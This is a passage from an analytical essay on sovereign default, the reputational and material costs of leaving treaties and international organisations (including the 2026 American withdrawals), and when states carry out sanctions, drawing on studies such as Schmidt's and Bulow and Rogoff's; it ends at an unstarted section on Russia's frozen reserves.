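Most studies test one explanation of repayment at a time. *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default* (Eberhardt 2021) compared how well reputation, punishment, domestic politics and spillovers from other countries predicted 141 debt crises in 102 developing countries, using a single statistical model. Reputation and spillovers had the largest effects. The effect of domestic politics was small and unstable, and punishment had no statistically significant effect.

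How much this means depends on how each theory is measured. Eberhardt measures reputation by the share of years since 1950 that a country has spent in default and the number of years since its last default. Eberhardt measures spillovers by conditions in other countries, such as their foreign currency reserves, or by the number of other governments in default, and punishment by how much it costs the country to trade, both in general and with five large creditor countries. The theory behind this last measure is that a country whose trade is already expensive will be more afraid of reprisals.

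This last measure is weak because the cost of trading depends on distance, ports and tariffs, and is little guide to whether anyone has threatened the government. The model also has no measure of lawsuits, the sanction that grew most over these years. Eberhardt acknowledges that punishment may appear not to matter because unobserved threats are hard to model. The spillover measures may also hide some of punishment's effect, since one of the trade-cost measures becomes marginally significant when they are left out.

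The definition of a crisis is another problem. Of the 174 crises in the full data, only 61 are defaults as a rating agency would define them. The other 113 are cases in which a country received an exceptionally large loan from the International Monetary Fund, and creditors have no reason to punish a government that borrows from the Fund to keep paying them.

Countries with worse records were less likely to have a new crisis, and Eberhardt takes this as a sign that a bad reputation disciplines governments. But the model compares each country with itself at other times. A country that defaults only once has a clean record in the year it defaults and a bad one in all the crisis-free years that follow. Worse records would therefore coincide with fewer crises even if no government cared about its reputation. The estimated effect is also implausibly large. A one-standard-deviation worsening of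 the record lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by 7.9 percentage points, when the average chance is only about 6 per cent. Eberhardt's comparison is therefore weak evidence against direct sanctions and not especially strong evidence for reputation.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

Counting sanctions can understate their effect, because a threat that works is never carried out. Suppose that 100 governments would like to default, but 95 of them pay because they expect to be punished otherwise. The other five default, and creditors punish two of them, neither of which pays. Anyone looking only at the defaults would conclude that creditors seldom impose sanctions and that sanctions fail, even though the fear of them secured 95 repayments. This is a selection problem, because the cases researchers can observe are mostly those in which the threat was too weak or the government too desperate.

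The rarity of gunboats, trade barriers and seized ships does not show whether sanctions are weak or strong. Sanctions could be rare because the threat of them is enough, or because nobody ever thought of using them. Tomz's search of newspapers has the same problem, because people may not mention a danger that everyone already understands.

Tomz's other test is better. If fear of force made governments pay, they should have paid strong creditors more reliably than weak ones, even if creditors rarely used it, but they did not. The test would miss an effect only if weak creditors benefited from other countries' warships. That may have happened to some extent, although under the Venezuelan settlement the blockading countries were paid before those that had stayed out.

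Another approach is to look at how investors respond to a threat. In 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt announced that the United States would intervene in nearby Latin American countries that did not keep order and pay their debts, a policy known as the Roosevelt Corollary. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2004), in *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary*, found that the bonds of countries in the American sphere of influence rose by an average of 74 per cent over the next year. Their repayment records had not suddenly improved, so reputation is a poor explanation for the rise. Investors may also have expected fewer wars and better-run budgets, and there is some evidence that they got both, but Mitchener and Weidenmier think gunboats and the threat of lost sovereignty were the main reason governments settled. The announcement alone was not always enough. Costa Rica stayed in default until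 the United States threatened to take over its customs houses, and settled in 1912.

Venezuela may be the clearest modern example. Until mid-2017 its government paid its bondholders in full and on time, even though the country was short of food and medicine and the government had defaulted on most of its other creditors. Press reports cited by Schumacher and colleagues give the risk of lawsuits as the main reason, since bondholders could have tried to seize Venezuela's oil shipments and foreign assets. A government that only wanted to look reliable would have had little reason to favor the creditors who could hurt it most, though Venezuela may also have hoped to sell bonds again.

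## Do states that leave treaties and organisations pay a lasting price?

The best evidence suggests that a state which leaves a treaty is slightly worse off for years, mostly in its dealings with the states that remain in it. Evidence that its reputation suffers among other states is weaker. Reputational damage is easier to measure in lending, because lenders that lose trust in a government can charge it more interest. For other partners, political scientists use signs such as how many new treaties they join with a state after it has left one. About half of the states that leave an international organisation later return.

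### Fewer treaties with the states left behind

Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, used the United Nations' public register of treaties to study how other states treat a state that leaves one. For 1945 to 2010, the register lists 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties and 1,430 withdrawals. Many of the withdrawals were cooperative, as when the members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved it together in 1991. In 572 cases, one state left while the others remained bound. Schmidt focused on the first state to leave each treaty, because one departure can prompt others, and this narrowed the set to 222 cases.

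Schmidt measured a state's cooperation with the leaver by counting the treaties it ratified each year that the leaver had already joined. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that already included the United States, so its score towards the United States was four. Schmidt then compared states that belonged to the treaty the leaver quit (fellow members) with states that did not (non-members).

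The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose fellow members' average falls from 1.5 treaties a year to 0.5 after an exit, while non-members' average falls from 1 to 0.5. Whatever made non-members ratify less presumably affected fellow members too, so the method attributes only the difference between the two drops, 0.5 treaties a year, to the exit.

This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Schmidt therefore matched each fellow member with up to five non-members that had joined treaties with the leaver at a similar rate over the previous four years. The matched states also resembled each other in power, level of democracy and trade with the leaver.

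Over the seven years starting with the exit, fellow members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the leaver than the matched non-members did. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after four. Without the exit, the 25 fellow members in the average case would each have ratified about 2.1 treaties with the leaver a year, or 368 between them over seven years. The exit reduced that total by 29. Ten years after an exit, fellow members were still joining fewer treaties with the leaver than before it.

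The penalty is therefore lasting but small, at little more than one missing ratification per fellow member in seven years. This alone would hardly deter a government that expected a large gain from leaving. But counting ratifications is a crude measure of trust, because a state may ratify a treaty with a hundred members without thinking much about any one of them. The count could miss a larger loss of trust in closer arrangements.

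The estimate also depends on the method. With an older statistical model, Schmidt found a drop of only 2 to 3.4 per cent. Schmidt considers that model biased for this kind of data. That is a good reason to prefer the larger figure, but not a reason to rely on its exact size. The effect was strongest after the Soviet Union broke up and weaker between 1962 and 1991.

Almost all of these 222 exits followed the rules, and states gave too little notice in only two. In February 2003 the United Kingdom gave four days' notice instead of the required three months when it left an agreement that had abolished visas for refugees. China gave no notice instead of the required six months when it left the International Rice Commission. The results therefore bear on Helfer's disagreement with Daßler and colleagues about whether lawful withdrawal harms a state's reputation. Even if a state that leaves lawfully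 keeps its reputation for obeying the rules, its partners seem less willing to make new commitments with it. The register does not cover states that stopped complying without giving notice, so the consequences of an open breach could be worse.

### Why non-members did not react

Withdrawals are public, so if one showed that a state was unreliable in general, non-members should also have become more reluctant to join treaties with it. Schmidt found no statistically significant change in their behaviour.

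Schmidt concludes that a withdrawal mainly damages the leaver's relations with the other members. The remaining members made a commitment with the leaver and have to defend the treaty in public after it leaves. They may also suffer material losses that outsiders do not, for instance if they keep their tariffs low while the leaver raises its own.

Reactions to two American withdrawals fit this account. When the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, the chair of the Least Developed Countries group, whose members belonged to the agreement, called the decision a "betrayal". After the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, Iran's president said that mutual trust had been destroyed. Japan and Australia, which were not parties to the nuclear agreement, reacted mildly, and Australia's prime minister noted that President Trump had long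 promised to leave. But as American allies, both countries had other reasons to be polite.

Another possible explanation is that the leaver and its fellow members were already drifting apart, which caused both the exit and the missing ratifications. Schmidt tested this by treating each exit as if it had happened two years earlier. If relations had been getting worse beforehand, the fellow members should already have been pulling back, but Schmidt found no sign of this. The test cannot rule out a political change at the time of the exit, such as the election of a government that wanted less to do with its neighbours.

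States that leave a treaty go on to join fewer treaties in general, which gives others fewer chances to join one with them. Schmidt found that this decline was no steeper towards fellow members than towards non-members, so it probably does not explain the gap between the two groups.

Leaving a treaty may also affect a state's reputation among non-members, who seemed to join slightly fewer treaties with a major power after it left one. Fellow members reacted more strongly when an exit was likely to attract attention, because the leaver was powerful, the treaty had many members, or the treaty was the charter of an organisation. Schmidt found no statistically significant effect in treaties with fewer than 19 members, so it is risky to apply the 7.9 per cent figure to a small group of governments.

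### France and NATO in 1966

In March 1966 France withdrew from the agreement that governed the presence of allied forces on its territory. France stayed in the North Atlantic alliance, but NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated the cost to the United States of leaving France at $175 million to $275 million.

France's exit could not have surprised anyone. President Charles de Gaulle had talked of leaving NATO since 1958, and the allies had begun preparing for it in the summer of 1965. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to avoid a quarrel, and even before the formal announcement, the State Department told American diplomats to be polite to France and avoid reprisals.

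Officials were still angry. When de Gaulle told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that American troops must leave, Rusk asked whether this included the soldiers buried in military cemeteries. The American ambassador in Paris, who had recommended civility before the withdrawal, recommended retribution after it. In April, senior American officials decided to press West Germany to offer terms for keeping French troops on German soil that France would find unacceptable. The German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, welcomed the idea.

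States outside NATO behaved differently. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. This is weak evidence of trust, since the Soviet Union had good reason to encourage a split among its rivals. Schmidt searched two months of *The Japan Times* and found 46 articles that mentioned France and NATO, but no statement about the crisis by a Japanese official. This silence is slightly better evidence, because Japan was aligned with the West and had no reason to encourage a split.

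After France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, NATO members joined fewer treaties with it relative to other states, as in Schmidt's larger study. The number had fully recovered by 1972, unlike in most of the study's other cases. Many officials had blamed the withdrawal on de Gaulle personally and expected France to return once he left office, which he did in 1969.

### One reputation or several?

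Scholars disagree about how widely a broken commitment damages a state's reputation. According to Schmidt, Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008) implies that a state that leaves a treaty signals that its commitments are not credible, and so finds it harder to attract partners. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations, which vary with the context and the issue, so a government could be known as an unreliable trading partner but a reliable ally. Others, such as the political scientist Daryl Press, doubt that reputation matters at all.

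To test how far the damage spreads, Schmidt sorted exits by whom they harm. Leaving an economic or security treaty usually harms the remaining members directly. Leaving an environmental or human rights treaty does less harm or spreads it more thinly. There were 129 exits of the first kind and 112 of the second, with some treaties counted in both.

After a state left an economic or security treaty, or an environmental or human rights one, fellow members joined fewer treaties of the same kind with it. Cooperation on other subjects suffered much more clearly after exits from economic or security treaties. A state that left a trade agreement, for instance, could expect its former partners to join fewer environmental treaties with it. After exits from environmental or human rights treaties, the effect on economic and security cooperation was weaker, and some of the decline seemed to predate the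 exit.

Only nine of the exits involved security treaties, so the evidence from the first group is mostly about economic treaties. The effects across subjects also weakened when Schmidt removed the treaties in both groups.

These findings don't fit either theory neatly. If states had one general reputation, non-members should have reacted too, but for the most part they did not. If states had a separate reputation on each subject, leaving a trade agreement should not have affected environmental cooperation, but it did. The damage seems to depend more on which states were partners than on the subject of the agreement, and it spreads to other subjects when the departing state has done its partners real harm.

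This does not show that general reputation is unimportant, because outsiders may learn very little from a single exit. Suppose they think one government in ten is generally unreliable. If unreliable governments leave a treaty in 4 years out of 100 and reliable ones in 3, an exit raises the chance that the leaver is unreliable from 10 to only 13 per cent. If reliable governments left in just 1 year out of 100, the same exit would raise it to 31 per cent.

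The first version seems closer to the facts. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) that most exits involve one state with a particular complaint about one organisation. An outsider that does not share the complaint has little reason to change its opinion of the leaver. Cole and Kehoe's theory similarly predicts that a broken promise will damage other relationships only if it reveals something relevant to them.

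The reason for an exit should therefore affect how far the damage spreads. In the early 2010s, Canada left the UN's tourism organisation, the tropical timber organisation and the body that oversees world exhibitions after passing an austerity budget. Any organisation that relied on Canadian contributions had cause to worry, but a military ally had much less.

### Broken alliances

Other states should learn more about a state's reliability when it breaks an alliance than when it leaves a treaty with proper notice. An ally that stays out of a war it promised to join has broken its word when its partner most needed help. Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) and *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), by Mark Crescenzi and three co-authors, examine whether breaking such promises makes it harder to form later alliances.

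According to Schmidt, Crescenzi and colleagues argue that states judge a possible ally by how it has treated other states with foreign policies similar to theirs. A small country that depends on a powerful protector, for example, would pay more attention to how the protector had treated other small countries than to its record with large ones. This kind of reputation is narrower than a general one, but it would still make some outsiders react to a broken promise.

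Schmidt's findings suggest that direct experience matters more. The non-members in the study had trade and treaty relations with the departing state similar to those of its fellow members, so they were the outsiders most likely to learn from the exit, but they did not react. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Schmidt looked mostly at lawful withdrawals. Outsiders may ignore a state that gives six months' notice but still avoid one that has abandoned an ally.

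### What leaving an organisation costs

Leaving an organisation is often a bigger step than leaving a treaty, because many treaties have no staff or budget. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, study formal organisations, meaning those with a founding treaty, at least three member states and a secretariat. They find 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The withdrawals involved 127 countries but only 90 of the 534 organisations.

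Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, a chapter of the same book, connect withdrawal with several losses:

- Analysts think that the country carries a higher political risk, and firms that rate such risks are more likely to downgrade it.
- Investors have less confidence in the country.
- Other states are less likely to sign treaties with it.
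- It is less likely to win one of the ten elected seats on the UN Security Council.

The damage also varies with the prior reputations of the state and the organisation. In their summaries of the book, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give the direction of these effects but not their size, so the summaries do not show whether the losses would deter a government with much to gain.

These losses suggest that a state's reputation is more general than Schmidt found. Investors and risk analysts are not members of the organisation. The whole UN General Assembly elects the non-permanent members of the Security Council, so a candidate needs votes from many countries that may never have belonged to the organisation it left. The results may differ because leaving an organisation attracts more attention than leaving an ordinary treaty. Schmidt also found a larger effect for organisations' charters.

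It is hard to separate the damage caused by withdrawal from the damage caused by the circumstances that led to it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states that leave tend to disagree with the other members about policy and to be losing power relative to them. A country in this position might lose votes and worry investors even if it stayed.

States that left suffered limited material losses on average. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested this on economic organisations, which make up more than half of the total. They had expected such a result for three reasons: governments tend to leave when they have little to lose, they can replace some of what they lose through other arrangements, and they may gain from leaving, for example by saving their contributions.

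The first of these reasons creates the same kind of selection problem that affects the study of sanctions. States that would have lost a great deal by leaving mostly stayed, so they are missing from the average. The limited losses among leavers therefore show only that states can leave some organisations without losing much. The second reason matters for the staying condition because a good substitute raises V, the value of the outside option, whatever happens to the leaver's reputation.

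### Leaving in order to bargain

Many governments that leave an organisation, or threaten to, want to change it. In Good Authority, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that two-thirds of withdrawals are attempts to negotiate. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. The United States obtained lower costs and dropped the threat before the waiting period for withdrawal ended.

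In the staying condition, a successful threat to leave raises B, the value of staying, by making the other members offer better terms. Even a government that would rather stay can therefore gain from making one. But it can't keep making threats indefinitely, because partners stop believing threats that are never carried out. This kind of reputation can push a government towards leaving, since it may have to carry out one threat to make the next one believable.

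About half of the states that withdraw later return to the same organisation. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, rejoined in 1962, left again in 1970 and rejoined in 1977. Such cases differ greatly from the permanent exclusion in Bulow and Rogoff's model. Remaining members often want the leaver's money, expertise or participation back, so they cannot easily make a credible threat never to readmit it.

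A state that returns may still have been harmed by leaving. It may come back because the organisation has changed or a new government has taken office, but also because leaving did it more harm than it expected. Even after it returns, others may be slower to rely on it.

When one state leaves an organisation, others sometimes follow. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas consider such chains unusual, though more likely when a powerful state leaves first. A chain makes punishment less likely, because fewer members remain to impose it and each new leaver has a reason to treat withdrawal as normal.

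### Does a new government inherit the old one's record?

In Amador and Phelan's model of debt, a change of government can restore a country's standing because the new government may be more reliable. If partners treat treaties the same way, a damaged reputation should recover when the leader who withdrew from the treaty leaves office.

Schmidt compared exits followed by a change of leader within six years with exits after which the leader stayed. Fellow members pulled back by about the same amount in both groups. This suggests that a reputation for leaving usually stays with the state rather than the leader, and that France's recovery around the end of de Gaulle's career was unusual. But the comparison includes successors who agreed with the withdrawal, so it does not show how partners treat a successor who reverses it.

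The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation. It withdrew in 1984 under Ronald Reagan and returned in 2003 under George W. Bush, when UNESCO had made reforms and the United States wanted international support for the Iraq war. It left again in 2018 under Donald Trump and returned in 2023 under Joe Biden. In 2025 it announced that it would leave a third time.

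A record like this can make partners cautious even when they trust the current president, because a new president can rejoin an organisation at once but cannot promise that the next one will stay. If partners expect each new presidential term to bring a one-in-four chance of withdrawal, they would put the chance that the United States stays for five terms, or twenty years, at about 24 per cent.

Cottiero (2026), in *Five Questions on America's Withdrawal from International Organizations*, adds that recovery may take longer after the current round of American exits. Earlier American governments often left one organisation to force reforms while remaining committed to the wider system. Cottiero thinks the present administration is hostile to international organisations in general. It has also cut State Department staff and closed offices, so a later government would have fewer people with the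 knowledge and contacts to rebuild relations.

### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. These withdrawals should be a good test of whether states have a general reputation, because the United States is unlikely to have had a separate dispute with each body. In the earlier example, one exit raised the chance that a government was unreliable from 10 to 13 per cent. Six independent exits would raise it to 38 per cent. But the American exits are not independent, and partners may treat them as a single fact about one administration.

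The list also represents a smaller withdrawal than its length suggests. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only six formal intergovernmental organisations among the 66 entries, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. About half of the 66 are UN bodies and agencies. Some, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership to give up. The United States belongs to about 90 formal organisations and is not leaving the United Nations, NATO or the World Bank.

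Even six withdrawals would be a sharp break with the past. The United States had previously left 18 formal organisations in total, and never more than two in a year.

Some of the best-known American withdrawals have not yet taken effect because of waiting periods. The United States decided on the first three in the table in 2025, before the list of 66.

| Body | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
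| Paris Agreement on climate change | Exit took effect on 27 January 2026 |
| World Health Organization | The United States has left |
| UNESCO | Exit takes effect on 31 December 2026 |
| UN climate convention | Exit due in 2027 |
| Group of States against Corruption (GRECO) | The United States gave notice on 28 September 2026 |

EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) gives the two climate dates and reports that 18 members of the House of Representatives attended the November climate conference in Türkiye to press for renewed cooperation. Their visit left the American position unchanged, but it reminded other governments that the next administration might reverse it.

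Other members have so far shown little interest in punishing the United States. Lee (2026) reports in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* that only Russia and Belarus had previously left GRECO, which the Council of Europe runs. The Council still praised the American contribution and said the group "remains open to resuming cooperation". In April 2026 the United States also won re-election to the UN committee that decides which civil society groups may take part in UN meetings. This is only weak evidence that its reputation has survived, because most regional groups put forward no more candidates than there were seats.

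The clearest loss so far is influence. Cottiero describes how China has placed more staff in the UN system and argued more forcefully for cutting the budgets of human rights programmes, while the United States has pushed back less. In June 2026, European and Latin American governments stopped China and Russia from removing a human rights post in a new UN office for Haiti. Other states can sometimes defend positions that the United States used to defend, but they choose which ones are worth the effort.

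A state that gives up its vote has less say over the rules even if everybody still trusts it. This loss of influence is separate from any loss of reputation, so in the staying condition it belongs in the gap between B and V, not in R.

Some of the harm from leaving falls on other countries. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme projected about 0.1°C more warming than it had a year earlier, assuming that countries keep their promises. According to Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026), the programme attributed the worse outlook to the formal American withdrawal. Such harm deters a state from leaving only if others respond to it. Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected observers to judge the November conference mainly by who took over the role that the United States had left.

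It is too early to tell whether other states will make fewer commitments with the United States. In Schmidt's average case, 25 fellow members would ratify about 52 treaties with the leaver in a normal year. A drop of 5.3 per cent after one year would be about three treaties, too few to notice without comparing many cases. Some of the losses that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found do not apply to the United States, which has a permanent seat on the Security Council and does not need to be elected.

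Schmidt's work gives reasons to expect both a strong and a weak reaction. Fellow members react more when a major power like the United States leaves, but many of the bodies on the list are obscure. Good Authority's *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations* notes that even the New York Times reported very little on the withdrawals, except for the one from the climate convention. In an interview with Duck of Minerva (2026), an international relations blog, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas accept that future exits may not follow the historical pattern.

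Partners can respond to an unreliable member by depending on it less, without punishing it. *Here We Go Again*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, describes how UNESCO has tried to protect itself from "America risk". When the United States announced its latest withdrawal, UNESCO's director-general pointed out that the country now provided only 8 per cent of UNESCO's budget, compared with as much as 40 per cent at some other UN agencies. An organisation that depends less on American money has less reason to offer concessions to stop the United States from leaving again or to persuade it to return.

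## When do other states carry out a threat to punish?

Other governments have made little effort to punish the recent American withdrawals. In the staying condition, even a severe penalty deters nobody if q, the chance that others impose it, is close to zero. That chance is often low because punishing another state costs money, and each government would rather leave it to somebody else. Once a state has broken its promise, both sides may also gain by settling.

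### What punishment costs the punishers

A government that stops trading with an offender also loses trade itself. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) cites an estimate that sanctioning countries typically lose the equivalent of 1 to 2 per cent of their trade with the target. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, also finds that the cost is usually small and short-lived. One reason is that governments choose when to impose sanctions and which kind to use, so they can avoid the expensive ones. Complete trade sanctions affected about 3 per cent of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s, but have affected less than 0.1 per cent since 2003.

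A small country may have too much to lose to punish a large one. Antigua won a case at the World Trade Organization over American restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend up to $21 million a year of its intellectual property obligations to the United States. Antigua had still not done so when *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2011) described the case. The United States supplied 58 per cent of Antigua's imports, so Antigua had more to lose than to gain from a quarrel.

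Even when punishing a violator would benefit every state, each may wait for the others to act, which economists call free riding. Suppose ten governments have an agreement. Each one that helps punish a violator loses 3 units of benefit but makes future violations less likely, which is worth 1 unit to every member. If all ten help, each loses 3 and gains 10. But a government that stays out avoids losing 3 and gives up only 1, so none helps.

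Governments can also free ride after agreeing to act. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations imposed sanctions but left out oil, partly because its members feared for their own economies, and the members later stopped enforcing the rest. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) found large differences in how much trade with Russia fell after 2022, even within the European Union. The fall was largest for Sweden, the Czech Republic and Poland, and among the smallest for Malta, Estonia and Latvia.

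A government outside the coalition can take over the trade that the sanctioning states have given up. Scholars call such a government a black knight. Its help leaves the target better off if it refuses to comply, and the sanctioning states can stop that help only by threatening the black knight too, which adds to their burden.

### Why both sides prefer to settle

*A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, by Bulow and Rogoff, analyses what happens after a breach. A country that owes more than it will ever pay wants to export its goods. Its creditors can seize some of the shipments, but the country loses more from a seizure than the creditors gain. Both sides therefore do better if the country makes a payment and the creditors let the goods through. They take turns making offers until one side accepts.

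Say that a year's exports sell for 100 abroad and are worth 25 at home. The goods spoil at a rate of 10 per cent a year (γ), the creditors could earn 10 per cent elsewhere (r), and the government discounts the future at 20 per cent (δ). Delay hurts the more impatient side more, so the creditors' share of the exports is

(γ + δ)/(2γ + δ + r) = 0.30/0.50 = 60 per cent

They therefore collect 60, unless one of two limits is lower. They can't collect more than the damage seizures would do, because the country could ship its goods without a deal and accept that damage. They also can't collect more than 75, the country's total gain from exporting.

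If seizures would cost the country 30 or 60, the creditors collect that amount, but if seizures would cost it 90, they still collect only 60. The creditors cannot seize goods until the country ships them, so a country that faces a very harsh threat keeps its goods in port and bargains. An even harsher threat does not change what either side loses by waiting.

The creditors may gain something by carrying out the threat. Suppose seizures cost the country 90, leaving it with 10, and bring the creditors 20. The other 70 is lost to legal fees, detective work and roundabout shipping. A deal leaves the creditors with 60 and the country with 40, so both prefer it to seizures. In this model, creditors never impose the penalty, although the threat of it is the only reason the country pays.

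For a state deciding whether to break a promise, the relevant loss is therefore what it would concede in the eventual settlement, which may be much less than the penalty on paper. It would concede less if the punishers had a better alternative. If the creditors could earn 15 per cent elsewhere, they would collect only about 55. It would also concede less if it could manage alone. If the goods were worth 50 at home, the creditors could collect no more than 50.

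Bystanders can also make punishment less likely. Bulow and Rogoff show that governments in the creditors' countries may pay part of the settlement to keep trade going, because stopping it would hurt their own importers and taxpayers.

In the model, each side knows exactly what the other can gain and lose, so they settle at once. Argentina held out against its creditors for almost two years after its 2014 default, and Bulow and Rogoff accept that hidden information could explain such delays. Money is also easy to divide, so two sides can meet halfway on a debt more easily than on whether a country should have nuclear weapons.

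### Shutting a violator out

Members of an agreement can often punish a violator just by denying it the benefits of cooperation and membership, which Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting. Medieval Iceland had no police, so its courts relied on ordinary people to shun outlaws. Members of the Universal Postal Union need not deliver mail to or from a state whose rights they have suspended. The World Health Organization can take away the vote of a member that does not pay its dues.

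Outcasting works only if the members have something to withhold. They cannot keep a violator from enjoying a healthier ozone layer, for example. The drafters of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, therefore created a benefit that members could withhold. Members may trade certain controlled chemicals only with one another, and they can suspend the trading rights of a member that breaks the rules.

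If states would lose a lot by shutting another state out, Hathaway and Shapiro recommend requiring them to do it. In 1992 the Security Council ordered all states to impose aviation, arms and diplomatic sanctions on Libya, which investigators suspected of involvement in the bombing of two airliners. Libya eventually handed over two suspects for trial. Hathaway and Shapiro think fewer states would have taken part if each had been free to choose.

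Outcasting is weak against a state with little left to lose, as Myanmar was thought to be in 2011. It is also weak against a state that contributes a great deal, because the other members lose that contribution when they shut it out.

Outcasting denies a state the benefits of membership, whereas a fine takes something the state would otherwise keep whether or not it remained a member. The threat of outcasting can deter a government that wants to cheat and stay, but a government that leaves has already decided to do without most of those benefits. In the staying condition, the benefits of membership count as part of the gap between B and V, not as part of S.

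Outcasting can still deter withdrawal if members treat outsiders as badly as they treat violators. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban applies to every non-member, so a state that leaves loses the trade automatically. This lowers V without anyone having to decide to punish the state.

### How often economic sanctions achieve their aims

The Global Sanctions Data Base is the most comprehensive record of economic sanctions. Its latest release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Felbermayr and colleagues use it to show that about 600 sanctions were in force in 2023, up from about 200 a decade earlier.

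The most common aim of sanctions is to defend human rights, which governments cited in 455 cases. About 40 per cent of these ended in full or partial success, 5 per cent in a negotiated settlement and 15 per cent in failure. The other 40 per cent or so are still in force. Sanctions therefore succeeded in about two-thirds of the cases that have ended, but that figure probably overstates how often they work, because sanctions that do not work tend to stay in place.

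Sanctions meant to prevent a war succeed more often than those meant to end one, and those meant to destabilise a government usually fail. Across all aims, the best-known earlier studies found that imposed sanctions succeed between a quarter and a third of the time. When researchers also count threats of sanctions, they find that targets change their policies in more than half of cases. As with debt, many governments that would give in do so before anyone punishes them.

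Researchers disagree about these figures partly because they must judge what caused a change of policy. Iacoviello cites the political scientist Robert Pape, who argued that many apparent successes of sanctions were due to military pressure or to decisions the target would have made anyway. The Global Sanctions Data Base relies on public documents and official announcements by the sanctioning governments, which have reason to present a retreat as a success.

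In *A meta-analysis of determinants of success and failure of economic sanctions*, Demena and van Bergeijk compared 37 studies and found that the studies' results differed mainly because of their data, control variables, publication quality and authors. They also found that sanctions were more likely to work when the two sides had traded heavily beforehand, as one would expect if the target has more to lose.

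Governments may have good reason to impose sanctions they expect to fail. Felbermayr and colleagues argue that imposing them makes later threats believable, including threats to other states. A government with many possible offenders to deter therefore has a reason to refuse the kind of settlement Bulow and Rogoff describe.

A target has little reason to comply unless it expects compliance to end the sanctions. Yalcin and colleagues find that governments seldom lift sanctions, and more than 5 per cent of those imposed in the 1950s are still in force. For a threat of sanctions to work, a government's promise to lift them must be as credible as the threat.

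### North Korea since 2003

In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which banned it from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Security Council discussed the announcement that April but imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear device. All fifteen members voted for the sanctions, which included bans on selling the country heavy weapons and luxury goods.

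The delay gave North Korea more than three years to work on a bomb outside the treaty. Other states disputed whether it had given proper notice, but they agreed much more easily to punish a nuclear test than a withdrawal.

North Korea already had fewer benefits to lose than most members. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries build civilian ones, had suspended its technical aid to North Korea in 1994. The Security Council tightened sanctions after later tests, and by the end of 2017 it had banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles. Most of North Korea's remaining trade was with China, so the pressure depended largely on China, which did not want its neighbour to collapse.

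The Council's agreement did not last. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea in 2022. In 2024 Russia, by then using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported on violations. The existing sanctions remained in place because they have no expiry date, but the vetoes made them easier to evade. Iacoviello, writing at the end of 2025, counts the sanctions among the prominent failures because North Korea has continued to develop nuclear weapons.

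### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to stop a Security Council veto from protecting Iran if it broke the agreement. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions. If a party to the agreement reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The United States, Britain or France could therefore use a veto to bring the sanctions back, and Russia and China could not use theirs to prevent it.

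France, Germany and the United Kingdom started this procedure, known as snapback, in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

The United States had tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after it left the agreement. Most of the Council held that it had given up the right to do so by leaving. A state that withdraws may therefore lose its power to punish others as well as its say in decisions.

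Snapback restored the Council's sanctions on Iran, but it could not make every state obey them. Russia and China rejected them as legally invalid. The United States has relied heavily on its own measures, which, unlike the UN sanctions, aim to stop Iran's oil sales. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, describes an American campaign called Operation Economic Outcast. In September 2026 the campaign extended to a Turkish bank that, according to the US Treasury, was set up to serve Iranian banks and so help China buy Iranian oil.

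The United States and Israel also carried out large-scale strikes on Iran around the start of March 2026, just after another round of American financial measures (Steptoe's *Sanctions Update*, 2026). This makes it hard to tell what the UN sanctions have achieved by themselves.

### Russia's frozen reserves

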